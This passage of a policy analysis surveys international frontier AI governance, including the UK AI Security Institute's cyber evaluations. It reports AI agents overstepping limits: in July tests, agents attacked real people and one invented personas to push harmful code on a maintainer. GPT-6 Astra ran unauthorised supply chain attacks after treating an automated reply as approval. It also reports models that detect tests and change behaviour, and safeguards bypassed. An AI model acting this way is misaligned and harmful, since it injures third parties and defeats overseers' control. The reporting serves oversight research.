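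The verbs in these texts show how firmly the signatories are bound. Signatories that "commit" to something are expected to do it, even when no court can enforce it. Those that "call for" something are asking others to act, and those that agree to "explore" something may decide to do nothing.

| Text | Who is to act | What they are to do | Kind of undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signatory states | Cooperate and "as appropriate act" | Loose promise |
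| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Sixteen companies | Hold back a model whose risks they cannot sufficiently reduce | Voluntary promise, which each company interprets |
| September call, first demand | Companies, none of which signed | Adopt safety protocols, test before release and admit evaluators | Request |
| September call, second demand | Governments and regional organisations | Coordinate standards and share incident reports | Request, partly to the signatories themselves |
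| September call, third demand | UN members | "Explore creating" an institution | Request to consider |
| Paris Call, evaluation | Governments, researchers and developers | Establish a common framework and publish non-sensitive results | Promise without a known deadline |
| Paris Call, incidents | Governments and developers | Strengthen warnings; study a cooperation mechanism | Promise, with one part only to be studied |
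| Paris Call, responsibilities | Developers and policymakers | Disclose risks, admit evaluators and build shutdown mechanisms; clarify liability | Promises about their own conduct |

In September, governments asked for measures that mostly depended on companies and states that had not signed. In Paris, a smaller group of governments got some of those companies to make promises of their own. This is progress on access, because OpenAI and Anthropic have now told six governments that they will make outside evaluation easier, but none of those governments gained a legal right to such evaluation.

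The Seoul promise is still the most demanding, because it covers whether to develop a model at all. The commitments reported from Paris cover what a company discloses, whom it gives access to and whether it can switch a model off. A company could keep all of the Paris commitments and still build a model that it would have had to abandon under a strict reading of the Seoul text.

### The criticism from CeSIA and AlgorithmWatch

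CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc's report notes the absence of shared risk limits. A shared limit would specify in advance which abilities or test results should stop a release. Without one, two developers could get the same worrying score on the same evaluation and make opposite decisions without either breaking its commitments.

A defender of the Paris Call could reply that common tests have to come before limits. If each laboratory uses its own measure of how much a model helps with biological weapons, a rule forbidding models above a certain score has no consistent meaning. This argument is fair, but it would be more convincing if the signatories had set a date for moving from tests to limits, because governments were already discussing thresholds in Seoul in 2024.

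AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, objected to the September call on different grounds. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, welcomed the wish to prevent harm but argued that politicians were losing control of companies rather than of a technology. He warned in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He said the European Union and the United States could act now by enforcing European rules and existing laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. He thought the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end the companies' irresponsible conduct.

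This is a strong objection to the European Commission's position, since the Commission asked companies for testing when it had its own laws to enforce. It is weaker against Moldova or Kenya, which would struggle to collect a billion-dollar fine from a company in California. For them, a slow international agreement may be the only way to get any say. Governments can negotiate and enforce existing law at the same time, but Spielkamp is right that negotiations can become an excuse for not enforcing it.

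### The United Nations bodies and the Geneva summit

The proposed institution could build on existing United Nations arrangements. According to a UN timeline, these date back to 2023, when an advisory body called for global governance of AI. In 2024 member states adopted the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, two political agreements that provided the mandate for a scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments. The General Assembly created both in August 2025.

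The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as delegates of their countries. They assess published evidence on what AI can do and what harm it may cause, without telling governments which policy to choose. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm. It published its first short thematic study on 21 September, the same day as the Norwegian-Finnish call.

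The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed both documents and encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the panel (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). He could only encourage them because the panel cannot demand anything. If OpenAI withholds an internal test result, the panel's members will not learn of it until it becomes public.

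The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum in which governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and campaigners. The General Assembly scheduled its first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. All UN members can take part, including countries that were absent from Seoul and Paris. But a forum that meets once a year is badly suited to emergencies, because a model can cross a dangerous threshold between meetings.

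The two bodies therefore cover only part of what Støre and Stubb have in mind. The panel can supply evidence for standards and the Dialogue already brings states together, but neither can verify anything. Giving one of them that job would require new powers, money and technical staff, as well as the consent of the states where the developers are based. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. The breach in July led more than 20 leaders to sign a one-page text, but the United States and China did not sign it.

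Switzerland is due to host the next summit in the Bletchley series, in Geneva in 2027. It signed the ministerial statement in Seoul but was not among the first signatories of either call in 2026, so it could present itself as a neutral host. Governments could use the summit to set a deadline for the common evaluation framework or to agree on a first capability threshold. The Swiss could begin with a narrow threshold, such as a model's ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, because testers can measure that more easily than a general loss of control.

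## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute as a tester of foreign models

At the Paris meeting in November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Most of those models belong to American companies, and no British law requires a company to submit its models for testing. The institute therefore shows how far a country can oversee foreign models through technical skill.

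The AI Security Institute began with a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised "even them". He announced the institute at Bletchley in November 2023, so the companies it tests had helped to make the case for creating it. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the government renamed it in 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

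### How the institute gets a model

Developers give AISI access to their models voluntarily. Several agreed at Bletchley to let government agencies test models before and after release, and by February 2024 AISI had begun testing before release. In its published updates, AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. In December 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind. Such a memorandum is a statement of intent that courts usually can't enforce. In May 2026 AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

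The institute often gets a version of the model that customers cannot buy. Developers put filters called classifiers around a model to block requests for help with, say, a cyberattack, and they let the institute switch these off so it can measure what the model can do if a filter fails.

Chinese open-weight models are easier to obtain. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart assessed one of them, Kimi K3, and found it less capable in cybersecurity than the leading closed American models. A test like this requires no one's permission, but a bad result comes too late to stop the release.

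The institute has more money than most bodies of its kind. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That puts the institute's budget at around $80 million. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, with early recruits from DeepMind and Oxford, and had announced an office in San Francisco. The government's November 2026 budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which does not give the institute's share.

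Britain has no frontier AI law, so no such law determines what the institute must publish. It publishes scores, test designs and accounts of its own mistakes. It avoids telling ministers what to do, at least in public. When the institute issued its first report on trends in frontier AI in December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the report was not meant to make policy recommendations.

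### One evaluation from access to report

The test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, illustrates the method. Anthropic supplied the model before deploying it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the testers started with capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which a model must find a weakness in a small system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

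Each puzzle tests only one of the many skills a real attacker has to combine, so the testers moved on to "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking control of it, and they estimate it would take a human expert 20 hours. They gave the model access to the network, told it to attack and counted how many steps it completed without help. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

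Mythos Preview finished three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The three successes establish that a model could carry out the whole attack, but ten attempts are too few to say how reliable Mythos Preview is, since a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly produce the same result.

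The institute's simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The testers therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and said they couldn't tell how it would do against a well-defended one. They also advised organisations on security updates, access controls and logging.

Anthropic later gave the institute a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three. The newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier one had failed to complete. The increase from three to six between versions could be luck, but completing Cooling Tower suggests a real improvement. A developer can make a model more dangerous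 without changing its name, so an overseer who tests only once, before release, may end up describing a version no longer in use.

### The July runs with live internet access

In July the institute's own testing went wrong during a comparison of an old simulated network with a new one. The institute ran seven models on the two networks, 122 times in total. The testers had switched off the developers' classifiers and left live internet access on so that the models could download tools. On 28 July security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and the institute stopped every run within an hour.

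According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions outside the test, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore acted outside the test in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol in one of its 35 (3%). These rates are a poor guide to how either model behaves alone, because some agents found and reused accounts that others had left behind.

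In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

The testers' share of the blame for this is disputable. In some runs they set the task up wrongly, so the agent believed it could not succeed within the rules. They also never told the agents how they could use the internet. But OpenAI (2026) points out that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack. Some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to succeed within the rules, so bad instructions can't be the whole explanation. The institute could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

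The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access, as Scientific American notes, so they didn't break out of anything, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### GPT-6 Astra and a harder network

In September the institute looked for the same kind of behaviour in a simulation. It tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, again with the classifiers off, to see whether the model would attack software outside its assigned task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

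The testers then rewrote the instructions to say exactly what was in scope, but Astra still did it occasionally. Unlike the older models, Astra often asked for permission first. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval even when it had worked out that no human had written the reply.

The institute's main doubt about these results is that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation. This could bias the figure in either direction, because a model may act more recklessly if it treats the situation as unreal, or more carefully if it treats it as a test.

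By contrast, OpenAI reported that in its own tests of realistic browsing and office work, Astra was much less likely than Sol to take harmful or unauthorised actions. Both findings may be right, since the tasks were different and the institute had removed a layer of protection. But a hospital that read only OpenAI's account would have thought that Astra, the newer model, was simply better behaved.

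The institute had said in April that its simulated networks were too easy, and it spent five months building one with proper defences. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute expected no model released in 2026 to break into the network. On 1 December the institute announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

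This result has limits too. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to respond to an attack, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Even so, the institute now needs a harder test, because it can't use one that every new model passes to tell which models are stronger. The institute is competent, but it has to keep renewing that competence. Mistakes in setting up tests affected both this result and the July runs, though the institute disclosed them, so outsiders can take them into account.

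### What changed after the tests

British ministers reacted quickly to the April test. On 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that new models could increasingly do attack work that used to require rare expertise. The institute's report on Mythos Preview mentions no change that Anthropic made to the model as a result of the test.

After the July runs, the institute changed its practices more than the developers did. It tightened its controls on internet access, began adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and introduced checks to confirm that a task can be solved in the intended way. It also planned an independent review by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI promised to review how it handles outside testing and to bring national institutes, independent evaluators and other laboratories together to agree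 on safer practices.

The September finding is harder to connect with any particular change. The institute said that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the behaviour it saw, and that developers may also need to contain and monitor their models. OpenAI had already named two dangers it had to guard against, unauthorised action by the model and criminals using it. The institute may have influenced this privately during testing, but the published report came after OpenAI had released the model.

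The institute's longer-running work on safeguards offers better evidence of influence. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. The institute probably deserves some of the credit because it works with companies to strengthen these protections, although companies have their own reasons to do so. The testers still found a way past the protections of every system they tested.

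### Whether expertise is enough

The institute's expertise has given it a great deal of influence over its own government. On 29 November it wrote in its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, while stressing how uncertain this was. The next day Burnham had the letter published, quoted it to MPs and announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

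Developers listen to the institute as well because of its expertise, but expertise alone does not give it authority over their decisions. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises evidence to MPs that each company still judges its own models by its own thresholds. If the institute had wanted to delay Astra in September, it could only have asked the developer to wait.

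There is also evidence that a company can withdraw voluntary access. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised this in the House of Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The institute had published its account of Mythos 5's conduct the month before, but the timing doesn't show that Anthropic was retaliating. After July, a developer could have had a legitimate reason to hesitate before sharing a model without its filters. Whatever the reason, the institute could not insist on access.

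There is less evidence that this dependence has made the institute timid. In August it named Anthropic's model as the source of almost all the misconduct in its tests, and in September it published an unflattering comparison of OpenAI's new model with its old ones. An agency that feared losing access would probably have been vaguer. Any effect might be harder to see, such as a test the institute decides not to request. OpenAI's promised review covers how the company assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, so OpenAI would help decide how demanding the tests of its own models are.

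MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want to end this dependence. *Guardrails for growth*, which the committee published on 18 November 2026, lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in British safeguards. The European Union already has some legal powers of this kind. The committee proposes a new regulator that could demand independent checks, pause risky training and prohibit a release. The institute would stay separate and supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks are acceptable.

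Keeping the institute separate from the regulator may help it keep its voluntary access. However, Society for Computers & Law does not explain how a British regulator would pause training in California. The regulator's practical threat would be to keep a model off the British market, which would also hurt British users. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

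Parliament has also had trouble questioning the institute. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute gave evidence in October, at a hearing where MPs also asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind how they work with it, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Such hearings give British voters some indirect way to hold the institute to account, while people in other countries who use the same models have only its published reports.

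### The international network of institutes

Other governments have built institutes too. In November 2024, ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety" and narrows the network's aim to agreeing on how to measure what models do. This probably made it easier for the American government to stay, since it had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

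Two institutes can publish different scores for the same model without either making a mistake, which makes it hard to agree on measurements. If testers in London give a model 100 million tokens and testers in Tokyo give it 2.5 million, the London team may find a danger that the Tokyo team misses. AISI found in 2026 that raising such token limits changes both a model's measured ability and the apparent speed of progress.

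Members have run joint exercises to find problems like this. Singapore led one that covered ten languages, in which safeguards tended to work slightly less well outside English. A test in English alone may therefore give a Kenyan government too much confidence in a model if many of its citizens will use it in Swahili. The exercise also found that human reviewers had to check the marks an AI model gave to other models' answers. In another exercise, reported in July 2025, members tested agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information, mainly to improve their testing methods.

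The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice. It lets smaller institutes learn from larger ones, but membership doesn't entitle Kenya to examine an American model before release. Britain has also made separate agreements with Australia and Germany to cooperate on AI safety and security.

### British law and diplomacy

Before winning the 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*), but it has not yet passed such a law. According to Chatham House, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in October 2026 that the government would consider legislation requiring companies to report serious AI incidents. This would improve access to information after an incident, but it wouldn't let the institute see models earlier.

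A separate cyber security bill that the government intends to pass would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Prime Minister's Office says the bill covers essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers, as well as data centres and companies that manage IT for others. The bill would protect the likely victims of an AI-enabled attack, but developers would still decide whether to release their models.

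Burnham has been more ambitious abroad. Although Britain did not join the Norwegian-Finnish call, he committed it to leading work on a global agreement on AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly in September. On 30 November he said he wanted the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. The compact would be based on keeping humans in control of AI, making developers open about risks, letting independent experts check their work, and using AI for good. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he suggested the independent experts might work inside the laboratories.

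The institute is central to this plan. Burnham has asked it to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and has repeated his offer to share its expertise with other countries. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute warned in a letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The G20 is a better place than Paris to seek a binding promise because it includes both the United States and China, but their membership also makes one harder to get. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

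Britain can arrange cooperation on AI without either superpower. On 12 November, Narayan and Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, signed a statement in Oslo under which the institute and a Norwegian body, AI Norway, will share testing methods and knowledge about the risks of advanced models. They will also explore cooperation on computing infrastructure and military uses of AI. Norway would gain expertise that would take years to build alone. But the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* creates no legal rights or obligations, and if a developer has given only the institute access to a model, Britain can't share that access without the developer's consent.

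## Singapore as a go-between for the United States and China

Britain's institute gets most of its access from American developers, and China stayed out of the testing arrangement made at Bletchley. A state that both superpowers trusted might be able to help each check the other's claims about AI, which Britain can't do. Singapore is a plausible candidate because it has good relations with both governments, companies from both countries operate there, and since 2025 it has hosted meetings where American and Chinese researchers agree on priorities for AI safety.

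### Tran's theory of brokerage

Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics sets out a theory of this role in *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026). The theory starts from the fact that nobody can fully explain why a large AI model gives a particular answer. Even an engineer who has the model's weights may be unable to trace the cause, and software that explains an answer afterwards may give a plausible reason instead of the real one. Some image classifiers, for example, mistook huskies for wolves because there was snow in the background. Companies have little incentive to solve this problem while racing each other, and governments increasingly treat detailed disclosure as a security risk.

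Oversight therefore shifts from the model to the procedures around it, such as certificates, outside audits and required disclosures. Tran compares this to the regulation of medicines, where officials approve a drug on the evidence of clinical trials even if nobody knows exactly how it works. Whoever runs a trusted procedure gains influence. The United States and China can't credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, so a technically able state with ties to both could certify systems, mediate, and translate between the two countries' rules. Tran calls such countries "technological swing states". They have expertise and some freedom to act but can't impose rules on others.

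Suppose a Chinese developer says its new model refuses to help anyone attack a hospital's network. American officials don't believe this, and the developer won't send them the model because they might copy it. A laboratory in Singapore could test the model in a secure room and tell the officials only whether it refused. The laboratory could also test an American model for Chinese officials in the same way.

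Tran's theory treats two problems as one: frontier models are hard for anyone to understand, and rival countries keep theirs secret. A neutral laboratory could overcome the secrecy if both sides gave it access, but it wouldn't understand the models any better than their developers do. Its certificate would mean only that a model had behaved well in the laboratory's tests.

### The evidence from South Korea, Singapore and India

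Tran describes three ways in which swing states gain influence. One is delay and hedging, which means putting off a commitment to either power while keeping ties with both. Tran's example is South Korea, an American ally that sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024. When the United States restricted sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China from 2022, the South Korean government obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might withdraw the waivers. South Korea had usefully gained time for its own companies, but it had not mediated between the United States and China.

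Selective alignment means working with different powers on different tasks without joining either camp. Tran uses Singapore as an example, citing mostly its infrastructure and rules. Undersea cables meet there, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft run large data centres there. In 2019 the government published a model framework for governing AI, which industry groups have used as a template. Tran argues that partners who can't see inside an AI system will rely on Singapore's audits and certificates.

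In normative intermediation, a state changes how others define a problem so that countries with different aims can agree. According to Tran, India did this when it hosted the G20 summit in 2023 and moved the discussion of AI from security towards development and inclusion. Later international negotiations kept some of that language.

No state in these examples certifies an AI system for Washington and Beijing or settles a dispute between them. Tran acknowledges some limits, describing the work as an initial exploration and not claiming that the three governments were following deliberate strategies. The evidence supports the claim that such states can keep their options open and shape the rules that others use, but the idea that they can broker between the superpowers is still a prediction.

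### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on what AI safety researchers should study. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) published the result as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Those from China worked mostly at universities and research institutes, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. All took part as individuals, so the text didn't bind their employers.

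Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. This time, the contributors listed in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) included people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group, Huawei and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Five of the 14 steering committee members came from Chinese organisations. The big American developers returned, apart from xAI. The list of contributors includes the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, but no US federal agency. Singapore had therefore brought Chinese state researchers together with American companies, but not with American officials.

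The participants agreed on research priorities in four areas: measuring risks, building safer systems, controlling those systems once they are in use, and preparing society for failures. The priorities include shared reporting of serious incidents, common risk thresholds, and tests of what an open-weight model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it to cause harm. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including that an agent should have no more access than it needs and that people should be able to interrupt it.

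Bengio and colleagues say the consensus is "not a policy document". They focus on what they call areas of mutual interest, where rivals lose little by cooperating. Boeing and Airbus, for instance, compete to sell aircraft but share safety information. This focus probably helped Chinese and American researchers agree, but it also makes their agreement weak evidence that Singapore could broker one that requires larger concessions. The consensus contains no promise from a developer to delay a model or from a government to allow a model to be inspected.

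Some of the research could eventually reduce the need for a broker. One proposal would build mechanisms into computing hardware to let a company, or even a state, prove it was keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets. If both superpowers trusted the hardware, they would have less use for a laboratory in Singapore. Other findings make a broker's job harder. Some models can now detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, so a neutral laboratory might certify a model that acts differently in use.

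### Singapore's dealings with both sides

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in Beijing on 21 November that Singapore wants to be a place where companies can test and use technology from any country. He gave driverless cars as an example. The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide already run commercial trials in Singapore, and the American company Waymo plans to start a service in 2028. This makes Singapore a useful market for both sides, but the companies don't have to show Singapore anything they would hide from each other.

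The Straits Times' *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* also contains the best evidence for Tran's idea of translation. Singapore's media and technology regulator and the Chinese academy that took part in the 2026 consensus have worked together to match up their frameworks for governing AI. Singapore has also matched its testing framework, AI Verify, to the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company that has documented a safety check for one country may be able to reuse the paperwork in another. Such comparisons save businesses money and could help officials understand each other's terms, but they do not establish whether a company's safety claims are true.

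Singapore's reasons for signing the September call for control of frontier AI fit the same approach. Wong said that the risks cross borders and argued that governments must keep looking for practical ways to build common ground and involve more countries, according to The Straits Times. Three days after the call, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said that countries with different rules could still agree on evaluation, incident reporting and communication. Tan hoped this would prevent reckless competition, Lee (2026) reported in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*. Singapore gave up little by signing, because the call was not binding and was not directed at either superpower by name.

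Singapore has been more cautious about a Chinese-led organisation than about an American-led one. In December 2025 it was among the first countries to sign the declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led AI coalition. China has invited Singapore to take part in its proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In September the digital minister, Josephine Teo, told Parliament that Singapore would weigh the invitation alongside its other international commitments, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026).

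### The direct channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have meanwhile begun talking about AI directly. At an earlier meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, four attendees told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). But that November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. They revived talks on an emergency channel in May 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos alarmed both governments.

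On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. They discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week. Their summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), but the White House said the two countries would set up an incident channel and hold another exchange by November.

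No published account describes a third state helping to arrange the dialogue between the United States and China. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* attributes the dialogue to Bessent and He. The Jakarta Post's opinion article *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (2026) objects that Southeast Asia "has no seat at this bilateral table" although it will use both countries' models in its banks and public services. Nothing announced so far would require either superpower to tell the Singaporean government if an American AI agent disrupted a port in Singapore.

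Singapore may still have had some indirect influence. Governments sometimes use unofficial meetings of experts, known as Track Two talks, to try out ideas before they negotiate. Retired US general Jack Shanahan told KPBS (*When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, 2026) that the nuclear agreement was possible only because of years of such talks. The Singapore meetings have a similar mix of people, and shared incident reporting was one of their priorities four months before the White House announced the channel. But warning each other about accidents is an obvious idea, and the United States and China had already discussed an emergency channel for AI in 2023. Think tanks and universities also run many Track Two meetings without help from a third government, including several in Shanghai and Beijing last summer.

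In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later, Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and for human control of the technology. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this.

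The channel also needs reporting rules that neither government has announced. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. Singapore could offer to help draft a common reporting form, but the United States would still need to pass a federal reporting law.

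### What would make Singapore a broker

The delegations at the 2024 talks in Switzerland could have had the same argument in any other country, which shows how little a venue can contribute. A broker has to provide something the two sides can't get from each other. If Singapore were a broker, both governments would give it information they kept from each other, and it would draw its own conclusions. The clearest sign would be Beijing or Washington accepting an unwelcome finding because it came from Singapore.

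There is no public evidence that Singapore has acted as a go-between for the United States and China on frontier AI. Singapore did more than host the consensus meetings. Its officials helped to run them, and its regulator compared the different frameworks, so it has a fair claim to be a translator. To certify models, it would need access to unreleased ones from both countries, and neither government has a strong reason to grant this while they can talk directly.

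Singapore's dependence on both powers could also weaken its claim to neutrality. In mid-November the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to Singapore and several other countries, because it saw a "higher-than-normal" risk that the chips would end up in China. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, diverted billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. Wong has said his government can help the United States check companies in Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*.

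That is a sensible offer from a country that needs American chips. But the new rules also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to such chips, and Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026) reported that two Chinese ministries have objected. A Chinese developer might reasonably hesitate to give an unreleased model to a laboratory whose government helps enforce American export controls. An American developer might have a similar worry, because Singapore is negotiating an upgrade to its free trade agreement with China and plans to work with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing.

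Singapore's dependence on both powers could also keep it honest as a broker, because it would lose a great deal if either caught it cheating. This incentive works best for routine tasks such as comparing rules. If a Singaporean laboratory found that a leading American or Chinese model was dangerous, the government would have to choose between publishing the result and protecting its trade or its supply of chips. Wong said that Singapore has room to navigate "so long as the two superpowers do not collide with one another". It would have the least room after a serious incident that each power blamed on the other, when they would most need a broker.

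## Rules tied to market access in the European Union and South Korea

Singapore can host tests and compare rulebooks, but it can't make a developer do anything. The European Union and South Korea have tried to gain that power by imposing legal duties as a condition of selling in their markets. Other industries have long worked this way. A carmaker in Detroit must meet European safety standards to sell a car in Germany, although no German inspector can close its factory. An AI law can likewise leave a Californian company free to build a model but bar it from selling the model in Berlin or Seoul unless it tests the model and reports serious failures.

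Rules tied to market access work only on companies that want customers in that market. They also work best on models that the companies sell, which became a problem in 2026, when models still in testing broke into other organisations' systems.

### Why the European Union is a contested middle power

The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the European Union's share of global AI computing capacity at about 5%, far behind the United States and China. By that measure the Union is a middle power in AI, and Schwab and colleagues include it in their list of twenty.

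The Union is, however, a much stronger lawmaker than the others. It can deny access to a market of about 450 million people. Its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, was also the only evaluation body in the study with the power to act on its findings. A critic could fairly object that European successes are weak evidence of what Kenya or Chile could do alone.

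Individually, the European Union's members look more like ordinary middle powers. France and Germany impose no binding duties of their own for general-purpose models and rely entirely on the Union's. It therefore makes sense to treat the Union as a group of middle powers that pooled their markets long before frontier AI existed. A new coalition would have to build the courts and other institutions that the Union already has.

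### What the EU AI Act requires

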